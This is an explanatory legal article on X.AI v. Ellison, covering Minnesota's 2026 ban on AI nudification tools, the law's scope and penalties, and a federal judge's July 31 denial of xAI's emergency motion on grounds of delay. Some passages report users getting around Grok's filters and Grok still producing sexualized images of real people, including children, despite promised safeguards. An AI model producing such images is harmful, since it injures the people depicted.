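# The Federal Court's Refusal to Halt Minnesota's Ban on AI "Nudify" Tools: X.AI v. Ellison

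## What does Minnesota's law ban, and what did xAI ask the court to do?

*X.AI LLC v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a 2026 Minnesota law, House File 1606 (HF 1606), that bars companies from letting people use their software to "nudify" images, which means altering or generating a realistic picture of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part the original did not show. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, is suing Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general. On July 31, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota denied xAI's request for an emergency order against the law, which took effect the next day. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News's *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

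### The words of the ban

The ban applies to whoever runs the software, not to the person who types the request. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, the text as enacted, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software service must not "allow" people to obtain or use it to nudify a picture or video. A second clause forbids the owner to nudify an image on a user's behalf, which covers operators who take an order and send back a finished picture. The state and the press both call this a ban on AI tools, though the law doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence". It applies equally to sites that only nudify images and to general image generators that will do so when asked.

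The ban's scope depends largely on the definition of "nudify," which has two parts, and an image must meet both. First, someone must have altered or generated the image to show an intimate part that was not in an "original unaltered image or video" of an identifiable person. Second, the result must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the intimate part is that individual's. A person is identifiable if she or anyone else can recognize her in the image, or if personal information displayed with it reveals who she is. Someone whose face is cropped out is therefore still identifiable if her name appears under the picture.

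The definition applies regardless of consent or publication. It covers a woman who asks an app to nudify her own photograph, and the company violates the law once she runs the tool, even if no one else sees the result. Because the definition refers to an "original" image, it is less clear whether it covers pictures made without an uploaded photograph. A user can type a senator's name and get a nude likeness that the model produces from its training data. The word "generated" suggests that legislators meant to cover this too, but a company could argue that there is no original to compare the picture with.

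The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from section 609.341 of the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), which defines terms for the state's sexual assault crimes. The definition covers "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being." It belongs to a body of law about touching, where touching the inner thigh matters whether or not the thigh is bare. Applied to pictures, it covers parts of the body that people show at any beach, and its breadth is one of the objections to the law. The sponsors started with a narrower definition. As introduced, the Senate companion bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), took its definition from section 604.32, and the Minnesota Legislature's amended version introduced the reference to 609.341.

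If someone uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to an image tool, asks for the same picture with her clothes off, and gets back what looks like a photograph of her naked, the ban covers the new image. Anyone who knows her can identify her, the image shows breasts and genitals that the original did not, and a reasonable viewer would believe the body is hers. If the person instead asks for a crude newspaper-style cartoon of her naked, the result still shows an intimate part missing from the original, but nobody would believe the drawn body is hers. The cartoon does not meet the second half of the definition, so the company that runs the tool has not broken this law.

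The ban does not apply to a service that requires the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image, meaning a substantial use of individual technical or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. If the colleague had made the first picture by hand in a photo editor, the editor's maker would not have violated the ban, even though the picture might look just as real and humiliate her just as much. According to FOX 9's *Nudificaton ban*, legislators made slight changes to the bill before the House vote to protect potentially legitimate uses of programs like Photoshop, and Representative Jessica Hanson, its chief author, spoke of the need to "respect art and the First Amendment."

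The exemption depends on the skill that the service requires, regardless of the user's own skill. A generator does not become exempt because a professional retoucher types one sentence into it. It is less clear how much work on a prompt would count as "technical skill," or whether the exemption covers an editor that offers a one-click AI feature alongside its manual tools.

The law bars anyone, whether or not they own the service, from advertising or promoting a service that does what the ban forbids. A marketing agency or a paid influencer can therefore break the law without having helped build the service. Counsel for RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, told legislators that nudification services advertised on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want," as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounted in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition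 to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

### Penalties and private suits

HF 1606 is a civil law, so violators don't face prison under it. The attorney general can sue a violator for a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use." A court could set the penalty far lower, but if each image counts as a separate use, a tool that made a hundred images would expose its owner to as much as $50 million. The text has no word such as "knowingly," which led to the complaint that it imposes strict liability, meaning liability regardless of what the defendant knew or intended.

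The money from penalties goes to help victims of crime. The original text sent it to the state's general fund for grants to organizations that serve victims of sexual assault, domestic violence, child abuse and other crimes. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the House's nonpartisan research department, explains that a later act of the same session redirected the penalties to a dedicated victims of crime account.

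The person in the picture can also sue, without waiting for the attorney general. She can recover up to three times her actual damages, including damages for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and attorney fees, and she can ask for a court order against the company. Minnesota courts have jurisdiction if either she or the defendant lives in the state, and she can file in her own county. The tripling may matter a good deal to someone who has lost work or paid for therapy. The state's penalty is probably the greater risk for a large company, because it accrues with every use and requires no proof of any victim's losses.

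The Minnesota act also has a clause preserving Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The clause does not settle how far Section 230 protects the owner of an image generator, because the company's own model makes the picture.

### From bill to law

HF 1606 was introduced on February 26, 2025. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606*, the official log of the bill's progress, shows little further activity until February 17, 2026, when Hanson became chief author. The House commerce committee held a hearing two days later. The Senate had already passed its own version in 2025.

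Three women testified before the committee. A man they all knew and trusted had nudified their photos. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and done the same kind of thing to more than 80 other women. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and to help find and notify the other women. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she learned of the images, warned that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and have a pornographic fake ready before the next lesson.

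Hanson argued that the legislature should target the tools themselves. She told the committee that the apps were in nearly every app store and that the legislature should not leave them available to predators or children. In March, RAINN told a second committee in written testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images of them. That supports targeting the tools, because a law that punished only the people who make the images would leave those victims with nobody to sue.

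RAINN's counsel also cited a study of an AI editing tool on a "prominent social media site" that she did not name. The study estimated that the tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, some 23,000 of them of children. This estimate reached the court indirectly, through RAINN's letter and then the state's brief. Even if it is far off, it explains why legislators were thinking about general-purpose products from large companies as well as obscure undressing sites.

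The House passed the bill 132 to 1 on April 23, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minnesota House Passes Bill Targeting AI “Nudification” Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 65 to 0 on April 29, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. (The attorney general's briefs in one place give May 4 as the date of passage, which contradicts their own statement of facts; the April dates match the other records.) Governor Tim Walz approved the bill on May 7, according to the journal of the Minnesota Senate (2026). The law was to take effect on August 1 and apply only to claims arising on or after that date, so it did not cover images that already existed.

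That left 86 days between the law's signing and its effective date. On July 16, Minnesota House Public Information Services' *New Laws Effective Aug. 1, 2026* (2026) listed the ban among the session's new laws, summarized the penalty, and named the two sponsors, Hanson and Senator Erin Maye Quade.

### xAI's suit and its motion

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and, with it, Grok Imagine, a tool for generating and editing images and video. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns the business, as The Next Web noted in *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. HF 1606 names no company, but Grok Imagine plainly falls within its general terms if users can get it to nudify real people, and by July several plaintiffs had gone to court to say that users had done so. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), listed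 a class action by five children, suits by two Arkansas families with daughters under 15, and one by a British lawmaker who had criticized Musk. These were allegations in other people's cases, and the state had an obvious interest in reciting them.

xAI did not go to court to defend nudification. Its own rules forbid users from "nudifying real persons," it says that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, and it has sued users whom it accuses of getting around its filters. On its account, then, company and state want the same pictures not to exist. The trouble for xAI lies in the word "allow." No filter on an image generator catches everything, and a company that stops nearly every such request may still owe up to half a million dollars for the one that gets through.

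xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law was to take effect. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* by AI Challenge Watch, which tracks legal challenges to AI laws, the complaint makes two connected First Amendment claims. The first is that the law restricts speech based on its content, which usually requires a state to meet a demanding test. The second is overbreadth, the rule that a law is invalid if too many of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. xAI brought a facial challenge, attacking the law as written rather than waiting for Ellison to enforce it. The complaint describes harmless uses of Grok Imagine, including a kindergarten teacher making a coloring page of a tyrannosaur, which Ellison's lawyers replied the ban does not cover.

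xAI sued only Ellison, in his official capacity, which is the usual way to ask a federal court to stop a state from enforcing a statute. An order against him would keep him from seeking the half-million-dollar penalties, but would not by itself prevent depicted people from suing xAI, because they can bring their own suits without his office.

xAI filed an emergency motion on July 29, two days after the complaint. (Some press accounts conflate the two filings; The Next Web dates the suit itself to July 29.) The motion asked for a preliminary injunction by July 31 or, failing that, a temporary restraining order (TRO) until the court could rule on the injunction, unless Minnesota promised not to enforce the law in the meantime. xAI supported the motion with one declaration and one exhibit, a company policy. The attorney general's office called this a thin record.

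xAI's complaint attacks the whole statute, but its motion asked the judge only to bar enforcement "against xAI," according to the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). If xAI had won the motion, the ban would still have taken effect on August 1 for every other company with an image tool.

### The two orders and the test for them

A temporary restraining order (TRO) and a preliminary injunction would both have stopped Ellison from acting against xAI, but they differ mainly in how quickly a judge can grant them and how long they last. A judge can grant a TRO within hours, with few filings, to preserve the existing situation until both sides can argue properly. If the judge issues it without notice to the other side, the federal rules limit it to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction comes after both sides have filed briefs, usually after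 a hearing, and can last until the case ends, which may take years. The losing side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction, but ordinarily cannot appeal the denial of a TRO.

xAI asked for an injunction within two days of filing, in effect seeking the longer-lasting order on the timetable of the shorter one, a temporary restraining order (TRO). Ellison's side wanted the court to deny the TRO and set a normal briefing schedule for the injunction.

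The legal test is the same for both. It comes from *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems*, a 1981 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Minnesota, and Judge Frank had himself applied it to both kinds of order in a 2016 case. A judge considers four things:

1. Likelihood of success: how probable it is that the party asking for the order will win the case.
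2. Irreparable harm: whether that party faces imminent injury that money or a later judgment could not repair.
3. Balance of harms: what each side would suffer if the judge refused the order, or granted it.
4. Public interest.

The party that wants the order carries the burden on all four factors. xAI therefore had to show, among other things, that it faced an imminent injury that a later win could not repair. Lost revenue rarely qualifies, since a court can usually make up for it with damages. When the opponent is a government, the last two factors merge, because courts treat the harm to the state from losing the use of its law and the harm to the public as one question. The state argued that legislators had voted 197 to 1 for the ban and that a court that suspends such a law injures the people who elected them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office repeated the tally in *Judge denies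 X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

Strength on one of the four factors can sometimes make up for weakness on another, but failure to show irreparable harm can defeat a request however strong the case behind it. The Eighth Circuit recently applied this rule even where free speech was at stake. In *Maixner v. Eidsness*, decided in 2026, a district judge had found that the plaintiffs would probably win on a First Amendment claim and had presumed the other factors in their favor. The appeals court reversed. It required a separate inquiry into irreparable harm, found too little evidence in the record to support any, and expressed no view on the constitutional question.

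The Eighth Circuit requires a stronger showing for a preliminary injunction against a statute than for one in an ordinary dispute between private parties. In a private dispute, the party seeking the injunction needs only a "fair chance" of winning, and the odds need not be better than even. Under *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds* (2008), a party seeking to stop enforcement of a law passed by a legislature must first show that it is "likely to prevail on the merits," and the judge considers the remaining factors only if it does. The court reasoned that judges should presume the democratic process behind a statute was a reasoned one and should not lightly suspend the result.

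In a contract dispute between two companies, a judge could grant an injunction to a challenger with a 40 percent chance of winning if the threatened harm were severe. Against a statute like HF 1606, a challenger with those odds would lose before the judge weighed the harm. xAI made its task harder by challenging the law on its face. In the two days it had allowed, it had to show that it was likely to prove the ban unconstitutional in a large share of its applications, not just in xAI's own case.

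## What did the judge decide on July 31, and why did xAI's delay count against it?

Judge Frank denied xAI's request for an emergency order on Friday, July 31. The only reason he gave was that xAI had waited too long to ask. He ruled the same day the attorney general's office filed its 13-page opposition, and his order is the next entry on the docket. The order is two pages long and contains one paragraph of reasoning, while xAI's supporting memorandum was at least 35 pages.

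The order is dated July 31, both in its filing stamp and beside the judge's signature. MLex's *US judge denies xAI bid to block Minnesota nude deepfake law* (2026) reported the ruling at 19:08 GMT that day, early afternoon in St. Paul. Accounts that date the ruling to August 1 confuse it with the day the law took effect.

### The order step by step

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota began its order by restating that xAI had asked for protection before August 1 and Ellison had asked for a hearing on the court's regular schedule.

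On July 31, the court wrote that it "respectfully denies the request for a temporary restraining order before tomorrow." The judge refused only to stop the law from taking effect on August 1, and left open whether he would stop it later in the month.

The judge explained his decision in two sentences. He noted that xAI had filed its motion on July 29, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it was to take effect, and wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." He based this cautious finding on xAI's conduct, without examining how the law would affect Grok Imagine or the company's business.

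Judge Frank cited one case in support, *Kohls v. Ellison*, a January 2025 decision by another judge of the same court. That judge found that a challenger could have sued the day the legislature enacted the law, so her delay weighed against an injunction. Judge Frank introduced the case with "Cf.," the signal lawyers use for a decision that supports a point by analogy. He did not mention that the Eighth Circuit had upheld the *Kohls* ruling in February 2026, which would have given the citation more authority.

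Before ruling, the judge had told the two sides to confer about an agreement that would maintain the status quo while he heard the motion at an ordinary pace. The obvious deal was for Ellison to promise not to enforce the law against xAI for some weeks, which xAI had requested as an alternative to a temporary restraining order. The sides could not agree, and the judge did not record what terms they discussed or which side refused.

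Because the talks had failed, the judge put the case on an expedited schedule. He converted the emergency motion into a motion for a preliminary injunction, gave Ellison until August 12 to respond and xAI until August 17 to reply, and set a hearing for 9:30 a.m. on August 19 in St. Paul. Ellison's lawyers had proposed the conversion, but they had wanted until August 19 to respond. Their brief was docketed on August 14, two days after the date in the order. xAI lost the TRO but got a hearing within three weeks, followed by a ruling it could appeal.

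The two halves of the order are not fully consistent, because if the harm was not immediate, the regular schedule should have been good enough. The judge most likely thought the harm was close enough to justify hurrying, but not so close that he had to decide overnight whether to suspend a statute.

### What the order leaves out

Of the four factors that govern these requests, the order addresses only irreparable harm, and only how soon that harm would come. It contains no finding on xAI's likelihood of success, no comparison of the harm to xAI under the law with the harm to the state without it, and no discussion of the public interest. It does not mention the First Amendment or otherwise indicate that the case concerns free speech. Ellison's lawyers had argued all four factors, but the judge used only their point about delay. That was enough, because a court can deny a request solely for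 failure to show irreparable harm.

Some accounts overstated the ruling. The Next Web reported that the judge had found that xAI had not shown the law would cause it irreparable harm, but the word "irreparable" does not appear in the order. Harm must be imminent to count as irreparable, so the report was close, but it presented a remark about timing as a finding on xAI's evidence, which the judge did not make until September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted the key sentence accurately in its July 31 statement, but it also wrote that the court "agreed" with Ellison's view that emergency action was "clearly unnecessary," which is stronger than anything in the order.

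A federal judge in California had refused xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026 on different grounds. The judge found that the company had not shown it was likely to defeat a state law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had been no quicker in that case. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect (Law360, *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, 2025), and asked for the injunction only in mid-January (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

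### Why waiting counts as evidence

A judge who grants a TRO or a preliminary injunction restrains a party that has not lost the case, usually after hearing little evidence, and may turn out to be wrong. Acting this early is justified when the harm cannot wait for a final judgment, but at the start of a lawsuit a judge has few ways to check whether that is true. One is to look at what the party asking for help did when it learned of the danger. People who expect serious harm soon usually act quickly to prevent it, so if a company has known of a threat for months without going to court, the judge has some reason to doubt that the threat is grave or near.

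In the *Kohls* appeal, the Eighth Circuit reasoned that a challenger's delay weakens the "sense of urgency" that judges expect behind a request for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes that phrase from the opinion. The same wording appears in disputes between businesses. The blog post *delay still defeats Lanham Act presumption of irreparable harm* (2026) describes a false-advertising suit by Skillz, a games company, against rivals who promised customers real opponents and no bots. The magistrate judge recommended against an injunction solely because of delay. Skillz did not ask for one until seven weeks after filing its complaint, and it had not shown when it first learned of the bots.

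Skillz waited seven weeks, less time than xAI. But Skillz was complaining about advertisements that its rivals were already running, so by its own account it was being harmed throughout the delay. By waiting, it showed that it could tolerate that harm. The same inference is harder to draw about xAI, because the law had not yet taken effect while it waited.

Courts also hold delay against a party because a last-minute suit leaves the other side and the judge too little time to do their work properly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office made this argument in its July 31 brief, which accused xAI of "manufacturing an unnecessary emergency" in a complex case about new technology and free speech. Ellison's lawyers had four days between the complaint and their brief.

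For this they relied on *Benisek v. Lamone*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that anyone asking for a preliminary injunction "must generally show reasonable diligence." Maryland voters had challenged the boundaries of a congressional district but did not seek an injunction until six years after the state adopted the map. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal to grant one, even assuming the voters would probably win their case. It treated their delay as a matter of fairness between the parties, which is a separate factor from irreparable harm.

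The state's brief combined the two ideas under one heading, "lack of diligence and irreparable harm." Judge Frank relied only on the idea that delay is evidence of a lack of urgency. He did not accuse xAI of treating the state or the court unfairly, and he did not cite *Benisek*. This matters because xAI's best replies weaken the claim that its delay shows a lack of urgency much more than they weaken the claim that it should have been more considerate.

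### *Kohls v. Ellison*

The case the judge did cite also involved a late challenge to a Minnesota law on fake images. In May 2023 the legislature made it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines a deepfake as a recording or image of speech or conduct that never happened, realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Offenders face up to five years in prison. In July 2024 the legislature widened the periods the law covers and required guilty candidates to forfeit their nomination or office.

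On July 26, 2024, the political commentator Christopher Kohls posted a mock presidential campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House, shared Musk's post, also without the label. Kohls and Franson then sued Ellison and a county attorney, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

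On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino refused to issue a preliminary block of Minnesota's political deepfake law (Whitford, 2025, *US judge won't issue preliminary block of Minnesota political deepfake law*). She held that Kohls had no standing, meaning no injury that would entitle him to sue, because nobody could reasonably mistake a labeled parody for the real thing. Franson had standing because she had passed the video on without a label. But she had sued 16 months after the legislature enacted the law, and the judge held that this delay undermined her claim to need emergency help.

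Franson appealed, arguing mainly that she had not really waited 16 months, because the legislature had changed the law in July 2024 and she had sued soon afterwards. The Eighth Circuit rejected this on February 9, 2026, in an opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces at length. The amendments had changed the timing and penalty provisions but not the basic prohibition, so the conduct she wanted to engage in had arguably been criminal since May 2023. Franson had voted for the law, so she could not credibly claim that she didn't know about it. She also argued that there had been no federal elections in 2023 for her to post about. The court answered that there had been state and local elections, and that her own complaint described a habit of sharing videos of "real politicians" without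 limiting it to federal ones.

The panel seems to have been irritated by the appeal. At oral argument in October 2025, Colloton asked the plaintiffs' lawyer why his clients were creating delay by appealing when they could have litigated the case to a final judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Doubts Injunction Need in Election Deepfake Law Challenge* (2025). The lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question. Colloton answered in his opinion that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance on matters that are unnecessary to a decision."

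The holding is narrow. An appeals court reviewing this kind of decision asks only whether the trial judge abused her discretion, and the Eighth Circuit concluded that Provinzino had not. It wrote that delay "may justify" refusing preliminary relief if the plaintiff has not adequately explained it. It did not require judges to refuse in such cases or set a number of months after which a delay is too long. Franson could still win a permanent injunction at the end of the suit, where different considerations apply. *Kohls* therefore allowed Judge Frank to count xAI's delay heavily, but another judge could have granted the TRO on the same timeline without contradicting the opinion.

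Older Eighth Circuit decisions point the other way. In March 2026, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, asked the full court to reconsider the panel's decision in *Kohls*. They quoted *McKinney v. Southern Bakeries* (2015) and *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023) for the rule that delay is significant only if the harm has already happened and a court can no longer restore the parties to where they were. The panel had not applied that rule. If that rule is good law, it would have helped xAI a great deal. The ban had not yet taken effect on July 31, so the harm xAI feared had not happened and an order that day would have kept everything as it was. However, advocates for the losing side wrote the petition, and Ellison's lawyers were still citing the panel's opinion against xAI in August.

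### The prediction-market suits

The state's most effective argument about delay was a comparison with other plaintiffs who sued it that summer. In the same session, the legislature had banned prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and that ban was also due to take effect on August 1. Three suits challenged it, and in each, both sides had time to brief and argue a preliminary injunction so that the court could rule before the deadline. The state's brief cites a decision of July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint. The dates below all come from that brief.

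| Suit | Governor signed the law | Plaintiff sued | Time from signing to suit | Days left before August 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction-market suit | May 26 | May 19 | 7 days before signing | 74 |
| Second prediction-market suit | May 26 | May 27 | 1 day | 66 |
| Third prediction-market suit | May 26 | June 3 | 8 days | 59 |
| xAI's suit | May 7 | July 27 | 81 days | 5 |

These dates put the first plaintiff's suit, brought by the United States government, a week before the governor signed the law. Either the government sued over a bill that the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet approved, or one of the state's dates is wrong. The comparison does not depend on that suit, because the other two plaintiffs sued within eight days of the signing.

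xAI had more time than any of these plaintiffs. There were 86 days between the signing of HF 1606 and its effective date, and only 67 in the case of the prediction-market ban. xAI had used up 81 of its 86 days, or 94 percent, when it filed its complaint, and 83 of them when it filed the motion.

The comparison also rules out one possible excuse for waiting, the otherwise reasonable worry that a judge would dismiss a suit filed in May as hypothetical because the law was not yet in force. The prediction-market plaintiffs got their arguments heard weeks before their law took effect, and *Kohls* had already treated challengers as able to sue on the day of enactment.

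The comparison is weaker in other ways. When the federal government sues a state, the case usually depends on whether federal law overrides the state's, which judges can often decide by reading the two laws. xAI was bringing a facial challenge under the First Amendment, which requires some account of how a law will apply across many different products and pictures. That takes more work, so a fair comparison would allow more time for it.

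### Does the inference hold up?

xAI told the court that it had "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features" once the law took effect. If so, the harm was to begin on August 1. Nothing happened to the company between May 7 and July 31 that an injunction could have prevented, and its failure to seek one in those months tells us little about how soon the harm would come. The state's brief complained that xAI had identified no irreparable injury "in the interim." It would have been strange if xAI had found one, since nobody could yet have enforced the law against it.

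Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), called the judge's suggestion about immediacy "a bit odd" given that the company faced up to $500,000 for a single use of its tool. His objection was roughly that waiting to sue doesn't make a harm less immediate. If a homeowner learns in May that the city will cut down an old oak in front of her house on August 1, and she goes to court on July 29, a judge may be annoyed with her for being slow, but the tree is still coming down in three days. Masnick thinks the law is plainly unconstitutional, but he is no admirer of Musk, and he also thought it "kind of silly" to have waited so long.

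Taken literally, then, the judge's sentence is hard to defend, but a similar argument is stronger. A homeowner desperate to save the oak would not have left herself only three days to persuade a judge, so her lateness suggests that she could live with losing it. Likewise, a company that truly expected crippling penalties from August 1 would have filed early enough for the court to hear both sides and rule by July 31. By filing on July 27, xAI accepted a high risk that the law would take effect before any judge had fully considered its arguments. That is some evidence that it did not regard a few weeks under the law as a disaster. But this argument is about how bad the harm would be, whereas the judge wrote about how soon it would arrive.

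Even this is open to doubt, because companies file late for other reasons. Masnick observed that such suits often come just before a law takes effect. Lawyers may think a close deadline will make a judge focus on the case, or they may be busy. If last-minute filing is common, it is weaker evidence of what any one company fears.

xAI could also say that it needed the time. A challenge to a new kind of law, on behalf of a product that millions of people use in different ways, takes research, and engineers would have had to work out what the ban required of them before the company could describe the damage. Some delay is surely reasonable on that account. Eighty-one days is harder to justify. The attack was on the law as written, and the wording had been final since the Senate passed the bill on April 29. The single declaration and the company policy that came with the motion do not look like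 twelve weeks' work. Musk's companies also knew this court. The petition by Schulman and colleagues cites a December 2025 ruling in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, a suit by his social media company against the same attorney general over the election deepfake law.

The judge's pace gives a rough estimate of how late xAI could have filed and still had a ruling by August 1. He ruled on the preliminary injunction on September 4, 37 days after the motion. At that speed, xAI could have filed its motion as late as June 25, seven weeks after the governor signed the law. The prediction-market cases moved more slowly. The first took 69 days to reach the July 27 decision, and at that pace xAI would have had to sue by May 24, only 17 days after the signing. A company might fairly say that 17 days was too short for a case this complicated, but it would be harder to say that about seven weeks.

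xAI waited 81 days, far less than Franson's 16 months, and the two also faced different risks while they waited. By the Eighth Circuit's account, Franson was under threat of prosecution for all 16 months, so she was tolerating the same injury she later called urgent. xAI faced no penalty under HF 1606 on any of its 81 days. In *Kohls*, it made little difference whether the judge counted the delay from the law's enactment or from its effective date. Judge Frank applied the *Kohls* rule of counting from enactment to xAI, even though counting from the effective date would have left no delay at all. He may have used "Cf." to acknowledge that difference.

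Judge Frank's reliance on xAI's delay is also easier to defend because he was refusing less than Provinzino had. Provinzino denied Franson an injunction that could have lasted for the rest of the lawsuit. On July 31 Judge Frank denied xAI protection only for the few weeks until he could hear the motion properly, and a weaker inference from delay can support that smaller refusal. The delay had to justify a larger refusal on September 4, when he also denied the preliminary injunction and wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm," as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

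## What could Minnesota enforce in August, and what changed for Grok users?

From Saturday, August 1, Ellison could seek court penalties against xAI or any other company whose software nudified images for its users, and the people in the pictures could sue too. The two sides had failed to agree on a truce, so xAI had no promise that Ellison would wait. HF 1606 has no grace period, so a single image made that first morning could have broken the law, and the state does not have to warn a company before suing it.

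The law stayed enforceable for 62 days, until the appeals court's order of October 2. Judge Frank declined to block it on September 4, and on September 9 he refused to suspend it during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

### What the state could do

Only a court can impose the law's penalty, which is at most $500,000 per violation. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) loosely described this as state regulators imposing fines of $500,000 per violation. HF 1606 lets Ellison use section 8.31, Minnesota's general consumer-protection enforcement statute, to demand documents and sworn answers from a company before he files anything, and to ask a court to order the company to stop.

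It is less clear whether the ban reaches app stores. Apple and Google do not own the apps that other companies sell through their stores, but they control whether people can download them. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to controlling a service that nudifies images. The ban on promotion is probably the greater risk for a store that features such an app or sells it advertising space.

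HF 1606 did not penalize users, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) noted. Someone who spread a nudified picture could still be liable under Minnesota's earlier deepfake statute or the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, and xAI had argued in court that those laws were less restrictive ways to address the problem. On September 4, the Attorney General's Office blurred the distinction between HF 1606 and those laws by describing it as a law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images," since a company can break HF 1606 without anyone publishing anything.

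### Whom a grant would have protected

xAI had asked for protection from one official and only for itself. Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that it could not have obtained much more.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop a government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The case concerned a federal policy, President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, but its reasoning should largely apply to a state law like HF 1606 too. The Court based its decision on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts their general power to grant injunctions, and that power is no broader when the defendant works for a state.

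Under *CASA*, a judge may still give a plaintiff complete relief even if other people also benefit. In the Court's example, one household wins an order making a neighbor turn down loud music, and the other neighbors benefit too. xAI's case is different because Ellison could leave xAI alone and still sue the owner of an undressing site. The closest case for wider relief would be a company that advertises Grok, because xAI could argue that its own protection was incomplete if nobody dared to promote its product.

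xAI's overbreadth claim might seem to justify a wider order, since a law that fails the overbreadth test is invalid for everyone. In *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) the Supreme Court wrote that a successful overbreadth challenge rules out "any enforcement" of a law until a court narrows it. But *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975) points the other way. Three bars had challenged a town's ban on topless dancing, which the lower courts thought overbroad, and the Court explained that a preliminary injunction could protect only the businesses that had sued. The town could go on prosecuting others. *CASA* strengthens that position.

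The other limit concerns private lawsuits. In 2021 Texas passed an abortion law that left enforcement to private people, any of whom could sue a provider for at least $10,000. Clinics tried to prevent those suits by asking a federal court for orders against the state's attorney general, a judge and a court clerk. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the clinics could not get those orders. It reasoned that even if the attorney general had some power to enforce the law, a federal court could not extend an order against him to every unnamed person who might sue.

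Under *Jackson*, xAI can still sue Ellison, because Minnesota gave him explicit power to seek penalties, whereas Texas had tried to leave its officials with nothing to enforce. But the decision closely fits the private lawsuits that HF 1606 allows. A woman whose photograph Grok has nudified doesn't act on Ellison's behalf and is not a party to xAI's case. Even with a TRO, xAI would have had to answer her complaint in a Minnesota court and raise the First Amendment there as a defense. It would have faced far fewer potential plaintiffs than a Texas clinic did, because only the person in the picture can sue under HF 1606.

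| Possible suit in August | After the July 31 denial | If xAI had won its motion |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison against xAI | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ellison against another provider | Allowed | Allowed |
| Depicted person against xAI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Depicted person against another provider | Allowed | Allowed |

A win for xAI could still have helped other companies indirectly. To grant the motion, the judge would have had to find that xAI was likely to prevail, and other providers could have cited that finding in their own suits. But the finding would not have bound other judges, and Ellison could have sued those providers in the meantime.

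Granting xAI's request would probably have changed more for Grok users in Minnesota than the table suggests. MPR News reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features in the state because it was concerned about fines. Without the threat of fines from Ellison, the company might have left those features on and accepted the smaller risk of private suits.

### What xAI changed in Minnesota

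xAI had promised to limit Grok by location long before August. In January, after a worldwide backlash over sexualized images of women and children, Grok said it would geoblock certain edits, meaning that it would refuse them according to where the user was. The promise covered edits of photos of real people in revealing clothing, in places where such edits are illegal, according to Fortune (2026). The company also restricted image generation to paying subscribers that month. These measures did not fully work. The Next Web cites an NBC News report that Grok was still undressing people in April.

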